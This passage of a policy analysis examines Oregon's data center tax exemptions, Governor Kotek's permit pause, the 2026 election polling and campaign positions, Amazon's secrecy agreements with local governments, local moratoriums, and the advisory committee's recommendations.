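| Required payment | None for 3 years, then a school fee | School fee | 25 percent of the exempt tax, up to $3.5 million |
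| Open to new data center deals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data center tax exempted in a year | $39.1 million | $233.6 million | $32 million, after some payments |

A city, county, port or tribe can sponsor an enterprise zone, alone or with others. A company applies for the tax exemption before it starts construction, and the county assessor checks that it meets the job and wage rules. A standard zone generally requires one new job or a 10 percent increase in the company's jobs there, whichever is greater. A company that breaks the rules can lose the exemption and owe back taxes.

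Sponsors can also negotiate payments beyond those the law requires. They keep that money, so a county that does not sponsor the zone may receive none of it.

The one-year block on data center tax breaks that Kotek accepted in February covers only standard zones. It stopped new deals around Hillsboro but left the two larger programs open to Amazon and others in Eastern Oregon. Business Oregon had to define "data center" to apply the block. Its temporary rule covered buildings whose main commercial purpose is to store, process, transmit or retrieve digital data, and excluded server rooms that only support their owner's other business. The rule was due to expire on December 1, but DEQ could use the same wording to decide unclear cases under the permit pause.

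### One Amazon campus in Boardman

Amazon's PDX 90 campus on Olson Road in Boardman has a long-term rural exemption. The Morrow County Assessor's *2025-26 GASB 77 Declarations*, an annual accounting of tax exemptions, lists the campus's exempt tax by taxing district, and the entries total about $37.1 million for the year.

Amazon makes payments in return. Gorman's *2024-25 Property Tax and Major Exemption Presentation* reports that companies in Morrow County's enterprise zones paid $15.8 million in 2024, about 18 percent of the $86.4 million their exemptions were worth. At the same rate, PDX 90 would pay about $6.8 million.

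| PDX 90 | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Tax without the exemption | $37.1 million |
| Estimated payments during the exemption | $6.8 million |
| Estimated saving for Amazon | $30.3 million |
| Tax after the exemption, if the property keeps its value | $37.1 million |
| Tax after the exemption, if it loses half its value | $18.6 million |

The last row may be closer to what happens. The state usually bases a data center's value on what its owner spent, minus depreciation, and servers lose value quickly. Owners also tend to appeal their valuations once an exemption ends. Amazon can replace the servers, but new equipment might qualify for a new exemption.

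Local services would not have received the whole $37.1 million. About $9.1 million of it is for bonds. Oregon districts collect a set amount to repay a bond, so taxing PDX 90 would mostly have lowered other property owners' bills. Another $7.1 million is for running the local schools, but the state evens out school funding between districts, so that money would mostly have reduced what the state paid. That leaves roughly $21 million for the county, the city and smaller districts, about three times the estimated payments.

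This also helps explain why local officials like these deals. When a community exempts a data center, taxpayers across the state cover most of the cost to its schools, while the zone's sponsors keep the negotiated payments. Hermiston's school superintendent told the advisory committee that her district usually recommends a school fee of 15 percent, the lowest the law allows, because that leaves more room to negotiate other benefits. The fee doesn't raise the district's total budget, according to the committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5* (2026).

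The benefits can be large for a small town. One data center company is covering more than 80 percent of a $240 million school bond in Boardman, and payments there also support home purchases and parks. Prineville now collects $10 million to $12 million a year in franchise fees on electricity, up from about $30,000 a month before data centers arrived.

Data centers also pay substantial taxes on their non-exempt property, and the pause does not affect this revenue. Wirkkala and Ferreira found that data centers paid $22.96 million in property tax in Morrow County, about 32 percent of all the county collected. The Hermiston Herald's *Eastern Oregon leaders praise data centers, look to future* reported Gorman's estimate that Amazon pays about a third of the taxes levied there.

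### Turning $1.2 billion of investment into public revenue

The assessors' 2025 figures make it possible to convert the petition's claim into public revenue.

| 2025 | Exempt data center value | Exempt tax | Payments received | Payments as a share of exempt tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrow County | $7.25 billion | $123.6 million | $23.9 million | 19% |
| Umatilla County | $7.54 billion | $119.7 million | $14.2 million | 12% |

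At Umatilla County's average rates, $1.2 billion of new data center property would owe about $19 million a year in tax. With the usual exemptions, it would bring in about $2.3 million in payments. The pause therefore puts at risk annual public revenue equal to about 0.2 percent of the investment the petition cites. Construction spending, utility fees and eventual taxes would be additional.

Deals can also bring in more than officials expect. In 2021, officials projected that Google's new data center in The Dalles would pay about $5.45 million a year in taxes and fees, assuming the property would be worth about $600 million. It delivered $9.8 million, according to Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*.

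### Delayed money and lost money

The cost to Umatilla depends mainly on whether the projects are still built there. If the city's $2.5 million a year would last 15 years, whenever it started, and money received a year later is worth 4 percent less, the whole stream is worth about $27.8 million today.

| What happens to the projects | Cost to the city in today's money |
|---|---|
| They start nine months late | $0.8 million |
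| They start two years late | $2.1 million |
| They never arrive | $27.8 million |

Umatilla has warned that the effects could last two years or longer. That is possible because a short permit delay can make a company miss a construction season or lose its place in line for equipment. But the two projects that are only under contract may not reach public comment before July, in which case the pause would delay them little or not at all.

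Even a delay can hurt a city that has already made plans for the money. Umatilla's voters approved a bond for a new police station, and the city promised households an annual credit equal to their share of the payments. The city expects industrial developers to help pay for the credit. If their money comes late, the city will have to fund the credit another way or let homeowners pay for the bond until it arrives.

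Developers would pay for the $12 million in water infrastructure, and Megaw reports that they could cancel it. Losing their money would be a real cost if Umatilla's residents need the improvements anyway. If the improvements are mainly for the new data centers, Umatilla can postpone them along with the projects.

The pause could plausibly lead to cancellations, since a company that needs capacity in 2028 might not wait for Oregon. The City of Hillsboro's *Data Centers and Hillsboro* (2026) lists "time to market" first among the factors companies consider when choosing a site. Ellen Harpel, a consultant on business incentives, told the advisory committee that fast permitting is a major attraction in Loudoun County, Virginia, because developers care so much about speed.

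A delay could also leave local governments better off. The advisory committee has recommended halving future tax breaks. If lawmakers did that and the $1.2 billion in projects still came, the companies would owe about $9.5 million a year in tax, roughly four times what they would probably pay under current deals. But some companies might go elsewhere, depending on how much the exemptions influence their choice of site.

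### Whether Oregon needs the exemptions

Tax Fairness Oregon, an advocacy group, estimates that data centers will save about $450 million in property tax this year. Albertine and Held's figures add up to about $305 million, but those figures are net of some payments and may cover an earlier year. Wirkkala and Ferreira put data centers' property tax payments at about $60 million statewide, not counting negotiated payments. By the $450 million estimate, data centers save about $7.50 for every dollar of property tax they pay.

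The $450 million works out to about $171,000 a year for each of the 2,630 direct jobs, or about $59,000 using Business Oregon's figure of 7,600 jobs. Both amounts are high for a program meant to create jobs, but they leave out the fees and infrastructure that data centers also bring.

These comparisons assume that companies would have built in Oregon without the exemptions. If a data center came because of an exemption, the county would not have collected the waived tax anyway. Jody Wiser of Tax Fairness Oregon argued that companies often choose a location first and work on their taxes later. She thought Oregon would still offer the best deal on the West Coast without the exemptions, partly because it has no sales tax. Steve Forrester, Prineville's city manager, said that incentives had helped close the city's first deals.

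Both could be right, because Oregon is more established now. Forrester told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee that the state was in a stronger bargaining position and should ask companies for more up front. Business Oregon staff said the incentives' effects were hard to prove because companies do not disclose how they decide. The evidence supports asking for better terms more clearly than it supports ending the exemptions.

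### The lawsuit over Hillsboro's tax breaks

Data center tax breaks cost the most per job in Hillsboro, where they total $84 million this year, or nearly $300,000 for each job. 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) cites these figures, which originally come from The Oregonian. The land use nonprofit filed the case against Hillsboro and Washington County on June 22. The other petitioners include a city councilor, Tax Fairness Oregon and the state's largest teachers' union.

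The case concerns 17 applications from eight technology companies, including Adobe, CoreWeave and Nvidia. The companies applied shortly before the block on new tax breaks took effect on June 5 (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court*). Some applications appear to be for updates to existing data centers, which suggests that a site can receive new exemptions as its owner replaces equipment.

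NTT Global Data Centers signed six contracts for one property. Each grants a five-year exemption, and the start dates are two years apart, so together they run from 2036 to 2051. The petitioners make three main arguments:

- The city had no authority to promise exemptions that begin after its enterprise zone ends. Hillsboro designated the zone for ten years in 2017, and state law ends all existing zones by June 30, 2032.
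- The city did not post the full terms of the contracts on its website for 21 days, as state law requires.
- Officials did not make all the findings the law requires, or lacked evidence for them.

The argument about dates looks strongest against the NTT contracts, which begin years after the program is due to end. The city could answer that the deadline applies to its approval of a project, not to the start of the exemption. The argument is weaker against Adobe's contract, which covers 2026 to 2032. The claim about public notice could affect all the contracts, whatever their dates.

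City staff have said they cannot deny applications that comply with state law and the council's policies. The county told Bartholomew it had reviewed the applications "consistent with the law."

If the petitioners win, the companies may not be able to fix the paperwork and reapply, because the block now bars new data center deals in standard zones. They could still build but would pay full property tax. The permit pause, by contrast, can stop a data center from being built but leaves its tax break in place.

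### Why Hillsboro and Umatilla disagree

Hillsboro's position changed quickly. In April, its staff told the advisory committee that data centers were part of a solid economic base and critical to other industries. The city then had 18 data center sites, developed or in progress, on 430 acres, about 8 percent of the North Hillsboro industrial area. Staff also noted that land prices were rising. By late July, after protests over the tax breaks, the council had imposed a 120-day block on new data centers. In October, OPB reported that city officials now supported the push to slow and regulate them.

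Nearby North Plains once considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but residents objected to expanding the city that far. Its council has now voted unanimously to start work on a permanent ban.

Officials in Eastern and Central Oregon told OPB that Kotek's pause had blindsided them. In September, when her push against data centers affected only state land, local officials had told Sierra that it was unlikely to slow construction in the east.

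The difference in outlook is largely financial. Wirkkala and Ferreira's figures show that Morrow County depends more heavily on data centers than Washington County, where Hillsboro is located.

| | Data centers' share of property tax collected | Data center operations' share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Washington County (Hillsboro) | About 1.2% | About 0.09% |
| Morrow County (Boardman) | About 32% | About 15% |

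Hillsboro can therefore wait for better terms. It also has other industries that want the same land, whereas Umatilla has built its plans around data centers. In a recap of a planning meeting, the City of Umatilla projected that employment would double by 2045, partly through growth in technology, and that data centers alone would need more than 1,000 acres. The city had only 470 acres of industrial land it considered developable.

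Such plans make a nine-month pause more alarming, but they also show how vulnerable Umatilla is to decisions by a few companies. At the meeting where the council declared its emergency, resident Mary Cahill asked whether the town had come to rely too much on data center money. Her question would also apply if Amazon slowed construction for its own reasons.

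## Voters, the election and the groups for and against

Most Oregon voters want a temporary halt to data center construction. Kotek moved toward supporting one in steps during a close race for reelection, and her Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, eventually supported one too. Kotek won on November 3 and has kept the permit pause in place. Some advocacy groups want a three-year moratorium, while the industry, construction unions and many officials in Eastern Oregon want building to continue.

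### What the polls measured

Nearly two thirds of likely voters favor a temporary ban on data centers, and more than 70 percent oppose a data center near their home, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). The nonpartisan firm DHM Research conducted the poll for OPB, probably as part of its September survey of 915 likely voters, which has a margin of error of 3.24 percentage points. OPB (2026) published that survey's first results on September 30 and said more stories on voters' opinions would follow.

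DHM had asked a similar question in a July poll that it paid for itself. DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) gives the wording as "Place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction." The firm surveyed 600 registered voters from July 23 to 28, by phone and through text messages that linked to an online questionnaire. It set quotas for age, gender, race, education, region and party so that the sample would resemble Oregon's voters. The margin of error was 4 points.

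| Policy, July 2026 | Support | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt on new AI data center construction | 66% (49% strongly) | 25% (11% strongly) | 9% |
| Tax breaks to attract AI data centers and the jobs they bring | 21% (6% strongly) | 73% (55% strongly) | 6% |

The halt had support from 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans, according to *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026). Those figures imply about 66 percent support among other respondents. Only about 144 respondents were Republicans, so their result has a margin of error of around 8 points, and Republican voters may be evenly split or slightly opposed.

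Opposition to tax breaks hardly varied by region, at 75 percent in the Portland area, 72 percent in the Willamette Valley and 73 percent in the rest of the state. That last region stretches from the coast to Idaho. Morrow and Umatilla counties, where Amazon has its largest campuses, have roughly 2 percent of Oregon's people, so a sample of 600 would include about a dozen of their voters. The July poll therefore gives little idea of what people who live near those campuses think.

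The question about a halt also mentioned no length or cost. Some supporters might change their minds if a pollster told them about lost construction work or tax payments, although the tax break question did mention jobs and voters opposed the breaks by more than three to one. Neither question covered a governor withholding permits. The results are good evidence that voters want a halt, but they do not show whether voters prefer nine months or three years, or whether they mind how the state imposes it.

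Nanguneri (2026) reported in *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* that the advisory committee had gathered months of public input. People choose whether to send comments or fill out an open survey, and those with strong feelings are more likely to do so. If the public divides as in DHM's July poll, 66 percent support a halt and 25 percent oppose one. If supporters are three times as likely to respond as opponents, they would then make up 89 percent of the responses from the two groups. If opponents are three times as likely to respond, supporters would make up 47 percent.

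More responses would not correct this error, because the same kinds of people would still be missing. A poll can also miss people who refuse to answer, but the pollster chooses whom to contact and can check the sample against the voter rolls. Public comments are more useful for finding problems that a committee has overlooked than for measuring public opinion.

### How Kotek and Drazan changed their positions

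Kotek has supported the industry's tax treatment since at least 2012. As a state representative that year, she voted for a bill under which data centers in enterprise zones would owe property tax only on their physical assets, not on the value of the company's brand or network, according to Nanguneri.

By the time lawmakers blocked some data center tax breaks in early 2026, Kotek had become more critical. She told reporters that the way Oregon had been adding freestanding data centers was "not sustainable," according to KTVZ. On July 2, she called Oregon a "cheap date" while promoting higher electricity rates for data centers, and she gave no sign of wanting to prohibit new ones (VanderHart, 2026, *Oregon governor says state is a ‘cheap date’ for data centers*).

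On August 7, she backed local moratoriums. Later that month, she said in a television interview that she thought Oregon should have data center growth "over time," if the state got the conditions right. On September 8, she supported a statewide moratorium until development was "done on our terms," KLCC reported. A month later, she sent DEQ the letter. Her September position was a large change from July, when she had wanted to wait for her committee, but it was consistent with the August interview because a moratorium can be temporary.

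Drazan attacked Kotek mainly over taxes. In an online ad on September 2, the narrator said Kotek had "rolled out the red carpet for data centers" with "more than a billion in tax breaks," according to Willamette Week's *Drazan and Kotek Lob Data Center Attacks at Each Other* (2026). The amount is plausible as a total over several years, since Tax Fairness Oregon estimates the breaks at about $450 million this year alone. But local governments sponsor the enterprise zones, and the program dates from the 1980s, so Kotek is responsible for only part of the tax breaks.

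The ad contradicted what voters assumed about the parties. In July, 59 percent of voters surveyed by DHM Research thought Republicans were more likely to favor tax breaks for AI data centers, and 18 percent thought Democrats were. DHM's John Horvick told Willamette Week that Drazan was trying to connect data centers to affordability, voters' main concern.

Drazan was also vulnerable on data centers, and the Democratic Party of Oregon called her "Data Center Drazan." She voted against the 2025 POWER Act on electricity rates for data centers. In the 2026 session, she opposed a proposal that would have stopped businesses, including data centers, from immediately deducting the full cost of certain equipment from their state taxable income. In late August she said she supported enterprise zones and opposed an "arbitrary moratorium," though she thought communities should be able to refuse data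 centers.

Drazan then changed her position as quickly as Kotek had, and the two announced their support for a moratorium within hours of each other, according to OPB's *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor’s race* (2026). The next day, Axios' *Kotek and Drazan spar over data centers* (2026) still listed Drazan as an opponent of a statewide moratorium. This was probably out of date, because OPB reported in October that both candidates favored one. The candidates continued to attack each other for not acting sooner.

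### The November result

In the September poll, 47 percent of likely voters supported or leaned toward Drazan and 46 percent toward Kotek, a difference well within the margin of error. Kotek led by 51.8 to 45.5 percent in early returns on election night (VanderHart and Dake, *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*, 2026). By November 6 her lead had grown to more than 8 points (OPB, *‘I’m back to work’*, 2026).

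The win was comfortable, but it doesn't show how voters felt about the permit pause, because both candidates supported a moratorium. Horvick had also said that voters cared more about affordability than about data centers, and that they tend to return to their usual party by election day.

Two results in Washington County are better evidence that data centers can decide an election. In May, Myrna Muñoz, a political newcomer who had made data centers central to her campaign, defeated state Senator Janeen Sollman of Hillsboro in the Democratic primary. Willamette Week's *Data Center Backlash Decided an Oregon Senate Race in the Silicon Forest* (2026) credited the issue with deciding the race. After the November election, Brannan (2026), in *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, attributed progressive victories in the county to anger over data centers. The winners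 were already in political disputes over data centers before taking office.

### Whether the pause was election politics

Kotek had strong electoral reasons to act. In the September poll, 38 percent of likely voters viewed her favorably, compared with 45 percent for Drazan. Her support in the Portland area was 54 percent, down from about 61 percent in the 2022 election. Horvick told OPB that some voters who "should naturally be Kotek's" were not yet supporting her, and that she had a month to win them back. A halt was well suited to appealing to these voters, since 77 percent of Democrats favored one.

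On the day Kotek backed local moratoriums, her campaign, Tina for Oregon, also published its own version of the announcement, *Governor Tina Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, which added an attack on Drazan's record on energy and climate.

The advisory committee, however, was not pressing Kotek to halt permits. Its co-chair, Margi Hoffmann, said in August that considering a moratorium "was not our charge." The committee's task was to work out how development could continue responsibly, so its schedule does not explain why Kotek decided to stop permits in the meantime.

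Electoral motives explain the permit pause less well than they explain the speeches. Kotek sent the letter four days before her last debate with Drazan but did not announce it, which would be unusual if she meant it to win votes. The pause also risked offending some of her supporters. She had received large contributions from unions such as the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which Willamette Week describes as an outspoken supporter of data centers.

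Kotek also kept the pause after she won. On November 6, she asked lawmakers to pass a bill on data center "oversight and standards" within the first 60 days of the session that begins on January 19. This is evidence against the idea that she meant to drop the issue after the election. It is weaker evidence of why she acted in October, because lifting the pause early would have been an embarrassing reversal and keeping it required no new decision.

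The election probably explains how quickly Kotek changed her position better than it explains why she moved toward restrictions. She had already criticized the industry's growth in early 2026 and accepted a block on some tax breaks, but she did not call for a statewide halt until the race was close and polls showed that voters wanted one. Her request in November was also milder than her position in September, because she asked for standards and, as OPB quoted it, did not mention a moratorium.

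### The groups that want a longer halt

At the September 8 rally outside the Capitol, a coalition of environmental, public health, farm and social advocacy groups called for a three-year moratorium, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield. Oregon Rural Action, which later published Kotek's letter, also wants a three-year moratorium. States Newsroom reported a crowd of roughly 100 people, Willamette Week reported several hundred, and a press release from the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026), reported "hundreds." The event combined a rally with a day of lobbying, so the size of the crowd may have changed during the day.

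Kotek's pause is shorter than the one the coalition wants, but it may cover smaller data centers. The coalition's demand covers new and expanding large-scale data centers, while Kotek apparently set no minimum size. The coalition also wants the Legislature to act, which would avoid the dispute over the governor's authority.

Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi, all Democrats, plan to introduce a three-year moratorium in the 2027 session. Muñoz is the sister of the candidate who defeated Sollman. The sponsors cited concerns about energy and water demand, the loss of farmland, tax fairness, community benefits and the industry's lack of transparency. Baumhardt (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*, reported that legislators in 15 other states had proposed pauses in the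 past year.

A three-year pause would give lawmakers time to write rules on all of these and revise them in later sessions. It would also greatly increase the risk that companies build elsewhere, because a developer that needs capacity in 2028 might wait nine months for Oregon but is unlikely to wait until 2030.

The industry also has critics outside Portland and among Republicans. Sierra reported that Jim Doherty, the Republican rancher and former Morrow County commissioner who doubts Amazon's account of its generator use, attended a House committee meeting on data centers at the Capitol on the day of the rally.

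### The unions, the industry and Eastern Oregon's officials

Construction unions have more to lose from a pause than the people who operate data centers. Finished data centers keep their staff during the pause, but electricians need new projects to replace those they complete, so even a temporary halt can cost them wages.

Kotek faces opposing demands from two groups that usually support Democrats. Environmental groups want fewer data centers, and construction unions want the work of building them. Drazan had a similar problem, because Republicans have traditionally supported tax breaks and large construction projects. Horvick called the politics "fuzzy" for both parties.

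The data center industry was campaigning for public support before the permit pause. In *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, Baumhardt (2026) traced the group Oregon Connects to the Data Center Coalition, the trade group that later objected to the holds on fiber-optic cables. The coalition had registered several similar nonprofits, including Connected Ohio and Pennsylvania Connects, and their videos resembled one another. The names could lead viewers to mistake a national industry campaign for a local one.

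Amazon has worked more directly with officials. In July 2023, less than a month after Kelly Doherty joined the Port of Morrow's commission, an Amazon representative emailed to congratulate her and offered to introduce her to two executives, according to OPB. Those executives made the company's case to legislators in September 2026. Amazon has also sponsored more events in Eastern Oregon. In October, it pledged $1 billion, days before it warned that the pause threatened jobs and investment.

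Local officials in Eastern Oregon, whose budgets depend on data centers, told Sierra that counties should decide whether to allow them. But neighboring communities share the electricity grid, the groundwater and the air.

### Amazon's secrecy agreements

Oregon Rural Action announced on November 17 that nine local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties have signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. They include the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, which had asked a court six days earlier to lift the pause. The group found the agreements through public records requests, according to OPB.

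The agreements renew automatically every three years. If either side withdraws, the agreement stays in effect for another five years, so a city that withdrew in December 2026 would have to keep Amazon's information confidential until December 2031.

Wastewater data is the clearest example of what the agreements can keep from the public. In 2017, Amazon refused to tell Hermiston what it was discharging unless the city signed one. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident quoted by Oregon Rural Action, said the region's data center boom was "built on a foundation of secrecy." She said Amazon was using the agreements to hide how much water it used, how contaminated its wastewater was and where that wastewater went.

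Amazon has since published some of this information. In 2026, it gave the advisory committee figures for its 2024 water use at each of its main Oregon locations. The figures cover part of what Davison asked about volume but not what she asked about contamination.

Under Oregon's public records law, a local government generally cannot exempt a record from disclosure just by agreeing to keep it secret, although the law protects trade secrets and some information that companies submit in confidence. But residents cannot use the law to get data that their city never received, and they may not know which records to ask for.

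Amazon has promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements. For the nine governments, the promise will matter most if Amazon also releases them from the agreements they have already signed. Otherwise, the five-year term of those agreements could keep older information secret long after the company stops seeking new ones.

The agreements make the financial claims harder to check. The city and county say companies are negotiating more than $1.2 billion in investment. If the agreements cover those talks, residents cannot easily find out which projects the figure includes or how likely they are to go ahead. The agreements do not weaken the legal argument that Kotek exceeded her authority.

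### Local moratoriums

Hillsboro was the first Oregon city to adopt a data center moratorium. At a special meeting on July 27, its council voted unanimously to stop taking new land use applications for data centers for 120 days (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*).

The period is short because, under Oregon law, a local moratorium generally cannot last longer than 120 days unless a shortage of sewers, water or other public facilities justifies it. The local government can extend it by up to six months at a time if it holds a hearing and shows that it is making progress on the problem. Hillsboro's first 120 days ran out around November 24. Hood River, in the Columbia Gorge, had renewed its own pause by mid-November, according to Walker's *Data center pause renewed*.

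The idea spread quickly during the summer. Salem's council voted in August to begin adopting a moratorium, and Clackamas County, southeast of Portland, considered one. A Clackamas commissioner running for reelection had said a month earlier that the county "can and should" have data centers. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* that she changed her position after hearing from residents.

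A local moratorium stops a project earlier than the permit pause does. A developer in Hillsboro could not apply for land use approval, while one in Boardman can still get local approval and have DEQ draft its air permit. A local moratorium also covers data centers that need no air permit, such as those with batteries instead of diesel generators.

Local moratoriums apply only where local officials want them. The places that have adopted or considered them do not include Morrow or Umatilla County, where Amazon's data centers are concentrated. If Oregon relied on local moratoriums alone, developers could move projects from Hillsboro or Salem to communities that still welcome them. A statewide halt prevents that, but it also overrides the communities that want data centers.

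## The advisory committee's report and the Legislature's choices before July 2027

A statewide law could set the same terms for communities that want data centers and those that don't. The advisory committee's final report gives lawmakers a long list of conditions for building data centers, but news accounts of it mention no recommendation for or against a moratorium. The 2027 session can run until June 27, four days before the permit pause ends. Most laws passed in the session will take effect months later, so DEQ could spend part of 2027 issuing permits under rules that lawmakers have already voted to replace.

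### The committee's assignment and members

The committee was to study other states' rules, find out what drives data center development in Oregon, and gather information on jobs, energy, water and land use, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026). It would then recommend actions to the governor. The assignment described a need for siting criteria "before further development occurs," which could be read as an argument for a pause. However, co-chair Margi Hoffmann did not think a moratorium was part of the committee's job.

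Hoffmann sits on the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. Her co-chair, Michael Jung, works on energy and climate policy. The other members are Dan Dorran of Umatilla County, Greg Dotson of the University of Oregon, Bill Edmonds of the University of Portland, Tim Miller of Oregon Business for Climate, and Jean Wilson of the investment firm Sandbrook Capital. Wilson is a renewable energy executive and a former president of the Oregon Environmental Council, according to Newsberg (2026). Judging by their listed positions, no member represents a data center company, a construction union or household electricity customers.

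The committee met online seven times between February 27 and August 4. The first five meetings covered economic development, water, land use, energy, and then affordability and tax incentives. Members deliberated in the last two. They also held more than nine hours of general listening sessions.

The State of Oregon lists no committee meeting after August 4, although Newsberg had reported that a final public meeting would be held on September 23. If the list is complete, the committee settled its final recommendations without meeting publicly to discuss the written comments it received that fall.

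At the first meeting, Jung described the committee's work as the start of a longer process. After receiving the recommendations, the governor decides when and how to take them to agencies and the Legislature, according to the State of Oregon's *DCAC Session 1 Facilitator Summary* (2026).

### The preliminary report

Kotek asked the committee for a cost-benefit analysis of Oregon's data centers by mid-September. Shortly before the deadline, she told it to synthesize its work instead, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). The committee published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions," with more considerations than conclusions. The headline of Baumhardt (2026), *Nine months in, Kotek’s Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions*, makes the same criticism.

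The disappointment was reasonable because legislators already had estimates of jobs and taxes from consultants, and of electricity demand from several agencies. They lacked a comparison of the benefits with the harm to the grid, water supplies and air. News accounts of the final report mention neither such a comparison nor a calculation behind its main tax proposal. Lawmakers may therefore have to decide whether to cut tax breaks by 50 percent, or by some other amount, without knowing how many data centers the state would lose under each choice.

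The committee also finished late. It had planned to issue its recommendations before the November election, then moved the deadline to the end of the year, according to The Portland Focal.

### What the committee recommended

In its final report, the committee credited data centers with bringing income, innovation and investment to Oregon, but called the scale and speed at which rising demand threatens to consume resources "both unprecedented and unsustainable." Hoffmann presented the findings to legislators on December 3. She told an interviewer that the state needed to send the industry "a clear market signal" about the standards it would have to meet.

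The table combines McNamara's account of the report with two stories from Focal News, which publishes The Portland Focal: *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) and *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026). The two stories are unsigned and differ on some details, so anyone drafting a bill should work from the report itself, which is on the Oregon Department of Energy's website.

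| Subject | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Siting | Keep data centers off the two most valuable classes of farmland. Create a 1,500-foot zone around homes and schools. Require a plan for decommissioning. |
| Electricity | Require clean energy at new data centers, and at existing ones over four years. Make large data centers help pay for grid upgrades and cut their demand at regional peaks. |
| Air | Require renewable diesel in backup generators by 2028 and phase out diesel generators by 2029. |
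| Water | Require monthly reports of intake, consumption and wastewater return, and long-term demand forecasts. |
| Taxes | Halve tax breaks for future development. End incentives for replacement equipment. Set a school fee of 30 percent. |
| Transparency | Ban secrecy agreements that hide effects on public resources. Identify parent companies. Create an industry-funded Data Center Office and a public dashboard. |

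### Siting and electricity

Focal News first described the 1,500 feet as a review zone, then two days later as a required buffer. Officials could still approve a data center in a review zone after a closer look, but not in a buffer. A square campus of 100 acres with a 1,500-foot buffer on every side would need about 450 more acres without homes or schools. Farms, roads and warehouses could use that land, but such a site would be hard to find around Hillsboro. It would be easier to find in Morrow County, where the farmland rule might matter more. Federal soil ratings can be higher for the same land when it is irrigated, so a law should specify which rating counts.

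The clean energy requirement would fill a gap in Oregon law, which does not require consumer-owned utilities to cut emissions. Focal News, citing ECOnorthwest, reported that data centers use about a quarter of Oregon's electricity and will use more than a third by 2030. Most of that demand is outside Portland General Electric's territory.

How much the requirement would cut emissions depends on how the law matches clean power to demand. If it compares annual totals, a company could buy enough solar power to equal its yearly use and still rely on gas plants on winter nights. Hourly matching would prevent this but cost more, especially during the long cold spells that most worry the region's planners.

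### Diesel generators and water

Phasing out diesel generators would address the pollution risk the permit pause leaves in place, if the deadline covers existing data centers. Focal News reports that the deadline covers "all" diesel generators.

Renewable diesel, the intermediate step, is made from fats and vegetable oils and works in ordinary diesel engines. It mainly reduces life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions. Engines without emission controls would still emit large amounts of nitrogen oxides, so people near the generators would get most of the benefit in 2029 rather than 2028.

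The deadline is ambitious because data centers' batteries last about ten minutes. Covering a ten-hour blackout would take 60 times as much storage, or about 16,000 megawatt-hours, since Oregon's data centers use roughly 1,600 megawatts on average. Operators could instead switch to gas engines if the law bans only diesel. Lawmakers could reduce the cost by allowing diesel generators with pollution controls.

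On-site backup power would also make it easier to carry out the committee's plan to cut data centers' demand at regional peaks. Without diesel, a data center would have to use batteries, move computing work elsewhere or do less of it.

Accounts of the report describe disclosure of water use rather than limits on it. Monthly reports would show how much water a data center takes in summer, which annual totals don't show. The term "wastewater return" suggests a volume, but regulators also need to know what is in the wastewater to tell whether cooling water adds to a local nitrate problem. A law could require a monthly nitrate test where the water leaves the site.

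### Tax breaks and secrecy

McNamara reports a 50 percent reduction in tax incentives, with further limits on their duration and scope. Focal News reports that the committee would halve the duration of the tax waivers. Cutting the incentives by 50 percent and halving their duration would have different effects because servers lose value quickly.

Suppose a data center would owe $10 million in property tax in its first year, and the amount falls by 20 percent a year.

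| Exemption | Tax the company avoids over ten years |
|---|---|
| Full exemption for ten years | $44.6 million |
| Half the tax for ten years | $22.3 million |
| Full exemption for five years | $33.6 million |

Halving the duration would reduce the benefit by only a quarter, because the company would keep its exemption while the equipment is worth most. The proposal on replacement equipment could matter more than either version, because without new exemptions for new servers, a company would start paying full tax on much of its most valuable property within a few years.

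The accounts also differ on the school fee. McNamara describes it as 30 percent of the tax a company would owe without any incentive, while Focal News describes it as 30 percent of the tax the company avoids. Both descriptions produce the same fee under a full exemption, but not under a half exemption. The $1.2 billion in projects that Umatilla says are at risk would owe about $19 million a year in full tax. With a half exemption, the companies would pay $9.5 million of that, plus a school fee of $5.7 million under McNamara's description or about $2.9 million under the Focal News description. A higher school fee could leave local governments less room to negotiate other payments.

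The committee wants to keep some tax breaks so that communities can bargain with companies. Sam Diaz, executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, urged lawmakers to eliminate them and spend the money on public infrastructure such as high-speed rail.

McNamara's wording of the secrecy proposal would bar public bodies from entering into agreements that "conceal public resource impacts," but they might still agree to protect a company's customer list or a planned land purchase. Because the ban would apply only to new agreements, existing ones would stay in force, including Amazon's in Eastern Oregon. Lawmakers could cover those too by making any clause that hides water, energy or pollution data unenforceable, whatever its date.

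The committee would also require developers, owners and operators to identify their parent company in permit applications, land use filings and requests for tax breaks, ending the practice of filing under a business name that hides it. This would help residents recognize a project early and help the proposed Data Center Office produce the official count that Oregon lacks.

### No reported dissent

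None of the three accounts mentions a dissenting member, even though Dorran's county was already challenging the permit pause in court. Nor do they report a recommendation on whether to continue it. Newsberg reported that in August the advisers avoided the word "moratorium" and wanted more transparency and more cooperation between state and local governments.

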